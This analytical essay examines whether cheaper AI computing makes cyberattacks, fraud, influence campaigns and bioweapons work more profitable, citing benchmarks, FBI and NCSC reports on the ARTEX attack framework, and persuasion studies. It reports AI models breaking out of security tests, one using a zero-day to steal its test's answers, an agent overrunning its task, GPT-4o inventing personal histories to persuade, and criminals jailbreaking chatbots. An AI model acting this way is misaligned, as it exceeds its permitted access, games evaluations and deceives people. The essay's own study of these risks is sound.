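Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet only a minority come to harm in any year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that this is because an attack on many people has to make a profit on average, not just work on some of them. A dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts they would open are worth.

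Suppose, using made-up numbers, that knowing the name of a person's dog lets an attacker into one account in 10,000, and that each account yields $50. Each name is then worth half a cent on average. Across a million people, the attacker would lose $5,000 if finding each name cost a cent, but make $4,000 if it cost a tenth of a cent.

Herley classifies attacks by how their costs grow. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack scales when doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost:

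C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Mass phishing scales, meaning that its cost grows more slowly than the number of targets. When an attack takes work on every target, twice as many targets cost twice as much. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attacks that scale reach orders of magnitude more people. A targeted attacker can compete only by choosing victims who are worth much more than average. That requires wealth to be concentrated in a few people and visible to attackers.

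By Herley's definition, an attack that an AI agent tailors to each victim does not scale, because the agent uses tokens on every one. A million victims still cost about a million times as much as one. But if the cost per victim is low enough, the attacker can afford to choose less carefully. Herley gives a condition for this. Let d be the share of people who would be profitable to attack, and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, choosing victims by some visible sign pays only if

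(how common the sign is among profitable people) / (how common it is among everyone else) ≥ T / d

If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be about 500 times as common among the profitable people as among everyone else. Few signs are that informative; by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. The table shows how the requirement changes with the cost of an attempt if each success earns $2,000.

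| Cost per attempt | Attempts that must succeed (T) | How much more common the sign must be |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 20 | 500 times |
| $20 | 1 in 100 | 100 times |
| $1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | No sign needed |

At 20 cents per person, an attacker can target everyone. The tokens for a long intrusion alone cost far more than that, but the cost of reading stolen files could come close to it within a few years. The Enron experiment cost about $20 per person in 2025. If that cost fell fivefold each year, it would reach 20 cents in 2.9 years.

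### Smart contracts, where a flaw has a price

Most hacking tests stop before the point where an attacker would make money. Tests on smart contracts are an exception. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that hold cryptocurrency and move it automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker withdraw the money directly, so researchers can run an exploit on a private copy of the ledger and count how much it would have stolen.

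Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a test made from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They did the work in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550 million. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 exploits reported since January 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

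These totals are a poor measure of profit. Every contract had a flaw that someone had already exploited, so the agents wasted no money on sound ones. A few rich contracts also dominate the totals. In the 541 past incidents that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected for *CyberChainBench*, the attackers' median profit was $49,000 but the mean was $2.1 million, and the largest theft made up almost half the total. On 200 of these cases, GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million in total at a cost of $2.39 per case, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case. But the researchers had told both agents the location and type of each flaw.

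A search of contracts with no known flaws comes closer to an attacker's real problem. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 recent contracts, again in simulation. Both agents found two new flaws. GPT-5 did it more cheaply:

| GPT-5's search | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| New flaws | 2 |
| Cost per flaw | $1,738 |
| Simulated takings per flaw | $1,847 |
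| Profit per flaw | $109 |

The total profit of $218 is less than a consultant would charge for two hours, and it leaves out the work of building the agent. But it depended heavily on timing and model prices. One flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was at stake, instead of about $2,500 in October. If prices fall fivefold each year, the same search would cost around $530 by December 2026. Xiao and colleagues also found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds over four generations of Claude models, in just under six months.

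How much attackers stole depended mainly on how much money the contract held. In 48 real attacks from 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the complexity of the code and the amount stolen. A cheap search for simple mistakes can therefore earn as much as a difficult search.

### Competition for the same flaws

Other people also discovered both flaws that GPT-5 found. Four days after the agents found one, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous rescuer withdrew the money the other flaw put at risk and returned it to its owners.

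Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, model this kind of race. Their agent system, A1, exploited 17 of 27 contracts in a standard set of past attacks, also in simulation. Its average cost per run ranged from $0.03 to $3.59, depending on the model. For the race, they assume that an attacker and a defender use the same tools and are equally likely to find a flaw first. The attacker takes the flaw's full value V, while the defender receives a bug bounty, a reward for reporting it, worth a fraction b of V:

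attacker's expected profit per scan = ρV/2 − c

defender's expected profit per scan = ρbV/2 − c

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw and c is the cost of a scan. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, a scan costs $3 and the bounty is 10% of a flaw's value, attackers break even when a flaw is worth $6,000 and defenders when it is worth $60,000. The winner can also increase its advantage by spending the proceeds on more scans. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, but the bounty on the same flaw pays for only about 3,300.

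Both break-even points are probably too low, because the formula assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. The best model that Gervais and Zhou tested, o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of runs on contracts that all had flaws. At that rate, the break-even points would be about $11,000 and $111,000.

The tenfold gap also applies only to defenders who work for bounties. A contract's owner could lose the contract's full value, and can scan it before putting any money in. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, a $3 scan that would catch it is worth paying for on any contract that will hold more than $3,000.

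Rival attackers reduce profits too. If GPT-5's search had faced one equally good competitor, its expected takings would have fallen from $3,694 to $1,847, and it would have lost about $1,600. When m attackers search equally well, each can expect a share of 1/m, so the number who can at least break even is

m = total takings / cost of one search

At October 2025 prices, only one attacker could search profitably. At $530 per search, about seven could, though none would make much if all seven took part. Victims would lose the same amount in either case. Herley similarly argues that, in cybercrime generally, independent attackers compete for the same victims and reduce one another's returns.

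Attackers who start sooner are more likely to win this competition. Gervais and Zhou estimate that A1 with o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attack if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and 21% if it started a week later. The estimate rests on only 19 incidents, but it suggests that attackers will spend part of any saving on scanning new contracts sooner. They can also scan contracts that hold too little money to have been worth scanning before.

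### Turning access into money

Smart contracts are unusually good targets because a successful exploit delivers currency at once, while breaking into anything else usually yields only access. Carlini and colleagues had a model operate a bank's website and set up a $500 transfer, for about $3 in tokens. But the real bank asks the customer for a second confirmation before it pays anyone new, so a thief would also have had to get past that check.

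Even a completed transfer may not be worth much because, as Herley explains, banks can reverse most payments once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recall, often without knowing that they are helping a criminal. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. A gang that recruits ten mules a week and uses each one twice can empty 20 accounts a week, whether it has stolen 100 passwords or 100,000.

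Herley's explanation fits the prices he reports, with stolen bank logins offered for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. If stolen passwords are plentiful and money mules are scarce, cheaper hacking mostly adds to the surplus of passwords. But his evidence is old, and cryptocurrency has since given criminals other ways to move money.

Ransomware gangs avoid the mules by making victims pay in cryptocurrency, but then their income depends on how many victims pay and how much. The share of successful intrusions that must end in a payment is

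break-even share = (cost of the intrusion + cost of collecting) / average payout

If an intrusion costs $168 in tokens and collecting the ransom costs another $300 in labour and services, a LockBit affiliate breaks even when 1.6% of victims pay at the 2024 payout of about $30,000. At the 2025 payout of about $5,000, 9.4% would have to pay, and still 6% if tokens were free. A fall in ransoms like LockBit's would therefore cost attackers far more than cheaper tokens could save them. Ransoms may also fall further if agents lead gangs to target smaller companies, which can pay less.

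Agents could still help an attacker who has stolen more accounts than the mules can cash out. The gang that can make only 20 transfers a week would gain a good deal from an agent that reads through the accounts it already has and picks out the 20 richest, while another thousand accounts chosen at random wouldn't help it.

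## What has been seen in real attacks

If cheap computing is changing who can carry out attacks, there should be more real attacks, more of them against neglected targets, and heavy use of inexpensive models. Attackers should also be succeeding with less skill than the work used to require. By early December 2026 there was reasonable evidence for all of this except the drop in required skill.

### Crime forums up to the end of 2025

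Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of change among ordinary cybercriminals. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. A program grouped the discussions by topic, and two researchers read and classified 3,203 of them. One of the two also read more than 20,000 others.

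The researchers compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the first, the "Stand-Alone Complex", agents replace most of the specialists in today's crime markets, and one person can use them to do the work of a gang. In the second, "vibercrime", coding assistants bring in more beginners and let criminal businesses run with fewer staff, but the markets work much as before. The researchers concluded that even the second future probably overstated the disruption up to the end of 2025.

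Forum users often speculated about AI but rarely described it working. Sellers advertised "Dark AI" chatbots that would discuss anything illegal, but the makers of one eventually admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than AI, while skilled programmers used it to save some time on routine code. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model discovering a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of using agents to run servers or cash out. AI had caught on mainly in spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

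Access and price both held users back. From late 2024, ways around the main chatbots' safeguards usually stopped working within about a week. Many users also hit their usage limits quickly and looked for cheap premium accounts. One joked that running a model on a whole project would use up all the credit by the end of the day.

The study's best argument for scepticism is that a useful new method normally creates a market. If agents had made crime much easier, someone should have been selling tools or guides on the forums, but the researchers found hardly any. This is good evidence about open forums but weaker evidence about invitation-only gangs and states, which the data don't cover. People with a profitable method also have a reason to keep it secret.

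The study's dates limit it more than its sample does. AISI found that larger token budgets helped most models released before about November 2025 very little. The forum data end a month later, just before capable agents became cheap, so they can't show what criminals did with those agents afterwards.

### The first cases

Most early accounts of AI-assisted hacking involved states. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an espionage group had used its coding assistant. According to Hughes and colleagues, the group had the model coordinate ordinary open-source tools so that it could work on a larger scale, rather than inventing new attacks. They also cite a rebuttal, which suggests that the failure rate was high and that the gains may not have made much difference. A high failure rate would matter more to spies like these than to criminals with thousands of possible victims.

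By July 2026 individual criminals were doing similar things. Axios reports that one person used agents to automate most of a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer, including writing the exploit, stealing data and negotiating with the victim. At one point, one agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds and carried on. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that found the attack, thought someone with no ransomware skills could have done the same.

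The attack may have had no way to earn money. Walton, the Expel analyst, noted that the model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the victim's data had not been locked in a way that allowed recovery. The agents had replaced much of the labour but not the judgement of an experienced criminal, who would probably have checked both things.

In a second case from the same month, a lone attacker used AI to carry out well-known attacks on cloud systems in 72 hours instead of weeks. If "weeks" means three, three weeks of labour would have cost only about $1,250 at Conti's average wage. The speed may have been worth more to the attacker than the saving, because it gave the victim less time to notice the attack.

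Some of the clearest evidence of what agents can do to real systems came from accidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, but at least one incident was more advanced. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models used a zero-day on their way into Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to the test they were taking. The best models could therefore already do things in real networks that no criminal had been caught using them to do.

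### From no visible rise to a "marked" one

On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, again reported no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. But three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

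These statements can all be true. The first two compare attacks in general with the number of flaws that defenders were finding, while the third is about attacks that use AI. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 incidents a month, 10 of which involve AI. If those 10 become 50 and the number of other incidents stays at 990, AI-assisted attacks have risen fivefold but the total has risen by only 4%. Investigations also take time, and an agency that has learned to recognise a tool can find it in older incidents.

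The NCSC linked the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and run an attack. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing, but attackers were using them with cheap open models or resold access. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others left the attacker with a foothold that agents or people could use later. In the second kind, the agent does the work of an access broker, and human criminals may carry out the rest of the attack.

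### ARTEX

ARTEX has received more attention than any other framework. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that a developer published it in July 2026 and attackers were using it by August. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX, which contains no model of its own, passes the work to whichever outside model the user has connected.

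By 13 November, when the FBI issued its alert, attackers had used ARTEX against organisations in at least ten sectors. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as control of an administrator's account, in under three hours.

The alert supports the cost argument. Investigators found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, in the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes this to the models' low cost, adequate ability and lack of visible safeguards. In July, Walton still thought hackers were more likely to use Claude or ChatGPT. A DeepSeek Flash model solved fewer Cybench puzzles than GPT-5.5 and cost more per success, so these attackers were apparently settling for a weaker model that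 was cheap to run and would do what they asked.

The choice of targets also fits the forecast that cheaper searches would lead attackers to neglected systems. ARTEX was good at finding ways in through supplier portals, old services, employees' apps and other systems that get less attention than a company's main products. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, adds that the attacks combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges. Each mistake might have seemed too minor to fix.

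The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remained available, and it continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, nine-tenths of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

ARTEX also resembles the secondary market that Hughes and colleagues had looked for and not found, but it did not come from the criminal underground. Hughes and colleagues had argued that criminals seldom invent new technology and mostly adapt what legitimate developers build, and the FBI's account matches this.

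### The attack on the European Commission

The best-known victim is the European Commission, which noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a POLITICO report that the EU's security team had identified ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. It was the first attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

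It is unclear what the attackers gained. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission caused part of the disruption itself by taking services offline as a precaution. An attack can therefore do its victim a lot of harm even if it earns the attacker nothing, which matters if the aim was to disrupt.

It is also unclear whether the attackers needed AI. People were getting into the Commission's systems before ARTEX existed. The Commission had already disclosed two other incidents in January and March 2026, and officials haven't connected them with this one.

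### Old weaknesses and unknown attackers

The NCSC's view is that the tools offer nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get, while the FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. These views seem to conflict, but the two agencies may have different people in mind. An agent lets a typical attacker, who already knows how to use the standard tools, work faster and at greater volume. It also lets a beginner who could not use those tools run attacks they couldn't run before.

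Published cases don't show how many such beginners there are. Investigators can often tell which tool an attacker used, but not how much they knew. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use ARTEX. A break-in that required little skill may therefore have been carried out by a skilled group that wanted to save time.

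Humans still choose the targets and supervise the agents, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the FBI's December warning. This limits how many intrusions one attacker can run at once. Someone who spends 30 minutes a day on each intrusion can supervise 16 in an eight-hour day, whatever tokens cost. If agents reduce that to five minutes, the same person can supervise 96.

### The price of staying unnoticed

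The NCSC found that the attacks it saw were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future frameworks might be quieter. Martin reports that this noise is the main advantage for defenders. Most cost estimates from tests leave out the cost of staying hidden.

Dawson and Wood tried to measure stealth directly. They built 14 simulated targets, based on cases in which agents doing authorised security work had given themselves away or caused damage. An agent could solve each one carefully or carelessly. Eight models made 771 usable runs, and a panel of three AI judges decided whether each run avoided the mistakes a careful professional would avoid. The agents solved the task in 527 runs, but avoided those mistakes in only 338 of them.

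If s is the share of successes that are clean, the earlier formula for the cost per success, C / p, becomes

cost per clean success = C / (p × s)

A clean success therefore costs 1/s times as much as a success of any kind. The last column below shows the published results with this factor applied.

| Model | Solved | Solved cleanly | Cost of a clean success, relative to any success |
|---|---|---|---|
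| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 1.8 times |
| GLM-5.2 | 87% | 50% | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | 1.6 times |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 35% | 1.2 times |
| All eight models | 68% | 44% | 1.6 times |

Kimi K3 had the highest success rate and the highest share of careless successes. Trinity's successes were usually clean, but it succeeded so rarely that it needed more attempts per clean success than Opus.

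An extra 60% would raise the typical cost of a success on Zero Energy from $168 to about $260, which is a small increase in money. But 60% is an average, and tasks differ widely. On one task the agents succeeded in 38 of 54 runs, and none of the successes was clean. By the rule for attempts that all fail, a clean success on that task would take at least 18 attempts on average, about 13 times as many as a success of any kind.

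Being noticed is the bigger problem for a spy who needs to get into one particular network. More than a third of the successes in this test were careless, and a spy who raised an alarm could not undo it by buying more tokens.

These figures are a rough guide to detection. No defenders were watching. Three of the tested models served as judges, and they also counted harm to other users' accounts or data, which a criminal may not care about. The judges agreed with one another on 90–94% of runs, but no human experts checked their verdicts. The agents had no instructions to be stealthy, so a user who asked for stealth might get better results. But Dawson and Wood say that agents in real security work made such mistakes even when explicitly told to avoid them.

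A careless agent can also waste money by continuing to work after it has solved its task. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved its task harmlessly but kept testing and tried to alter an existing project. Extra work like this uses more tokens and gives defenders more activity to notice.

An attack that triggers alerts can still succeed if it finishes before defenders respond. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces traffic that may trigger alerts, but that defenders have little time to respond before it reaches its goal. If an attack sets off an alarm at the start and the victim responds at a random moment in the next 24 hours, a three-hour attack finishes before the response 88% of the time. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, does so 36% of the time. A well-secured network therefore helps even when it can't keep an agent out, because it slows the attack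 and gives defenders more time to act.

### What the reports miss

Investigators can study only the attacks that someone noticed, which probably makes AI-run attacks look noisier than they are. Suppose 60 of every 100 such attacks are noisy and 40 are quiet, and defenders notice 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They will see 48 noisy attacks and 4 quiet ones, and conclude that 92% are noisy.

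It can also be hard to tell which tool an attacker used. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) notes that ARTEX may leave its own name in the traffic it sends ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). A careful user can remove the name, and an intrusion through a private framework may look like the work of a fast human. The states and gangs with the best tools are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the known cases. The finding about DeepSeek has the same weakness if the copies of ARTEX that investigators could examine belonged mostly to careless attackers.

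Other pressures lead people to exaggerate the role of AI. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Public attention can also lead people to overstate AI's role. The FBI's first alert appeared during a series of outages at Microsoft, US banks and other organisations, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them.

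Even official accounts of attacks can change. The FBI's alert describes an attack through a ConnectWise backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In the version reproduced six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attack led only to "attempted sign-ins". If the later wording is right, the attackers may have entered far fewer customers' systems.

The rise is probably real, because the NCSC and the FBI reported it separately. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The size of the rise is much less certain, because the FBI's December warning named no victims and gave no count of incidents. Even less public evidence exists about profit. Without knowing what attackers spent on computing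 and what they earned, nobody can say whether these campaigns were profitable or were experiments that cheap tokens made affordable.

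## Fraud, influence campaigns and biological weapons

If cheap computing helps attackers mainly by letting them try repeatedly and check the results quickly, it should help less with fraud, influence campaigns and biological weapons than with hacking. A hacking agent can often test within seconds whether an attempt worked, and it can repeat many attempts on a private copy of the target. A fraudster has to wait for a person to respond, a propagandist may never find out whether anyone changed their mind, and a laboratory worker may wait weeks for a result. The evidence mostly supports this prediction, though cheap computing helps fraudsters in another way.

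### Fraud

Personalised phishing messages were already cheap before agents could hack well. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of producing 1,000 of them at $10 and the time at under two hours.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automated phishing emails work. The researchers' tool searched the web for information about each participant, wrote an email and sent it. They divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups and counted how many clicked the link in the email.

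| Emails | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 33% to 73%. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing, which probably made them less suspicious than most people.

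The AI emails cost about 4 cents each. Researching and writing a comparable email by hand took 34 minutes, which would cost nearly $6 at the wages Conti paid. But the human experts in the experiment sent the same email to their whole group, and it worked as well as the AI emails. One good email is therefore enough for 25 people with similar interests, and AI saves little money. It saves much more when the targets have little in common.

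Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profit:

profit per email = (chance of a click × chance that a click leads to payment × average payment) − cost

They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136, so an AI email brings in about $1.72. Sending it costs about 14 cents, including a minute of a person's time at Russian wages. They estimated that building the tool costs $16,120. The first row below is their estimate, and the others change one assumption at a time.

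| Assumption | People to target before breaking even |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10,213 |
| Tokens are free | about 9,960 |
| Half as many clicks lead to payment | about 22,400 |
| The tool costs $500 to build | about 320 |

Tokens are already so cheap that making them free would hardly matter. Cheaper computing helps far more if a coding agent can build the tool. The payment rate also matters a lot, but it is the least reliable number in the estimate because it comes from legitimate online marketing.

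Recent cases suggest scammers use AI mostly for conversation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, a group probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent people for a "task scam", which lures victims with offers of easy online work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some prompts by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot.

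A scam like this depends more on patience than on long reasoning. Suppose a chatbot sends a victim 1,000 short replies and rereads 10,000 tokens of the conversation before each one. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, that costs about $1. A person who spent a minute on each reply would need 17 hours, which would cost about $170 at Conti's average wage. With a chatbot, one scammer could keep hundreds of conversations going and afford to continue with people who seem unlikely to pay.

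Refusals are also a weaker barrier here than in hacking. As Heiding and colleagues point out, a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so a model that refused to write such emails would also refuse honest customers.

These cases show how scammers use AI, but not how much more money they make with it. A scammer who holds ten times as many conversations still has to persuade people to pay and then get the money out of the banking system.

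### Influence campaigns

AI now persuades people better than human experts do in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

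| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

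Extra tokens therefore make the model more persuasive, but very few are needed. Six replies of that length total roughly 2,400 tokens, which cost about 10 cents as output from GPT-6.2 Astra. Participants' time cost much more. Hackenburg and colleagues paid them about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation.

In the fourth experiment, a model and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that giving away pennies may be weak evidence about larger decisions.

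The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a method that could reach people without their consent. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

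Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured the cost of getting people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent about $200 on social media advertisements, which led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which the model accounted for 5 cents. If one conversation in 20 lastingly changes someone's mind, each persuaded voter costs $74, and running the model for free would lower that only to $73. When they offered people $1 to take part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 had a conversation of at least two messages.

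They put the cost of persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements at $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But they assumed the advertisements would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their survey, while the chatbot would be just as effective. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts. With the median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth as much as the chatbot.

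Better models could narrow that gap. The 2025 study found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which reports experiments with 19,145 people, found newer chatbots more persuasive than such advertisements. Doubling a chatbot's effect would halve the cost of persuading each voter, which no fall in token prices could do.

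Campaigns have had the same difficulty. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters contacted.

Covert operators put much of their effort into finding an audience and looking credible. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to several social media platforms and managing activity there. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described community of experts.

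Influence campaigns that use AI have often failed to find an audience. OpenAI's first report on them covered five, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Cheaper tokens would have let them generate more of these replies without attracting real readers.

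There is some evidence that chatbots can also persuade people who aren't paid to listen to them. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o argue with users of a Reddit forum. It changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's human users, partly by inventing personal histories, although the people it argued with had come to the forum to debate. The limit on reach also doesn't apply to a company or government that already controls a popular chatbot. A shift of one point among its millions of users might be enough to decide a close election.

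### Biological weapons

Repeated attempts are much less useful in laboratory work than in hacking. Thirty attempts take five hours if each takes ten minutes on a computer, but more than a year if each takes two weeks in a laboratory. Running the experiments in parallel requires more people, space and materials. A failed experiment may also give little sign of what went wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants then spent eight weeks in a laboratory, with goals to reach but no written procedures.

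Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which was not a significant difference. Only nine people completed the series in all, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much today's models would help.

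AI helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written questions, multiple-choice tests and programming tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

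The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing it. Together they suggest that AI can make up for much of a person's missing knowledge but less of their missing practical skill. Someone who already has the skill and the equipment could therefore gain more from AI than the participants in the laboratory trial, who had no training or experience.

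Cheaper tokens make little difference here. A novice can already ask a model thousands of questions for a few dollars, so price was probably not what held the participants back. A more capable model might help them more, especially if it could watch their work and correct mistakes. A single success could also do so much harm that even a small increase in its probability would matter, whereas a small rise in the success rate of phishing mostly means a few more thefts.

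### The four domains compared

Checking whether an influence campaign worked is expensive, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Counting likes costs almost nothing, but likes don't show whether anyone changed their mind. A simple survey needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to detect a one-percentage-point change in an evenly divided opinion. At $1 per answer, that costs $78,000, far more than the tokens for most campaigns. Without a way to tell which messages worked, an operator can't pick the best of a thousand attempts.

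| Domain | Cost of checking an attempt | Cost of a failed attempt | Main limit other than compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Usually almost nothing | Only tokens on a private copy, but possibly detection on a live network | A model that will cooperate, staying hidden, collecting the money |
| Fraud | Little, but the scammer must wait for a real person to respond | A few cents, a lost target and perhaps a blocked address | Getting people to pay and moving the money |
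| Influence | High, because changes of opinion are small and hard to measure | Usually little, because most people ignore the message | Reach, attention and credibility |
| Biological weapons | High, because results take time and laboratory work | Time and materials, with a risk of injury or discovery | Practical skill, equipment and materials |

These domains overlap most where attackers use fraud to get into a network. An intruder who sends a phishing message to 50 employees needs only one to fall for it. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the intruder has a 92% chance of getting at least one password. The emails would cost about $2 at the 2024 price, and the intruder could check a stolen password by trying it.

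## What defenders gain from the same falling costs

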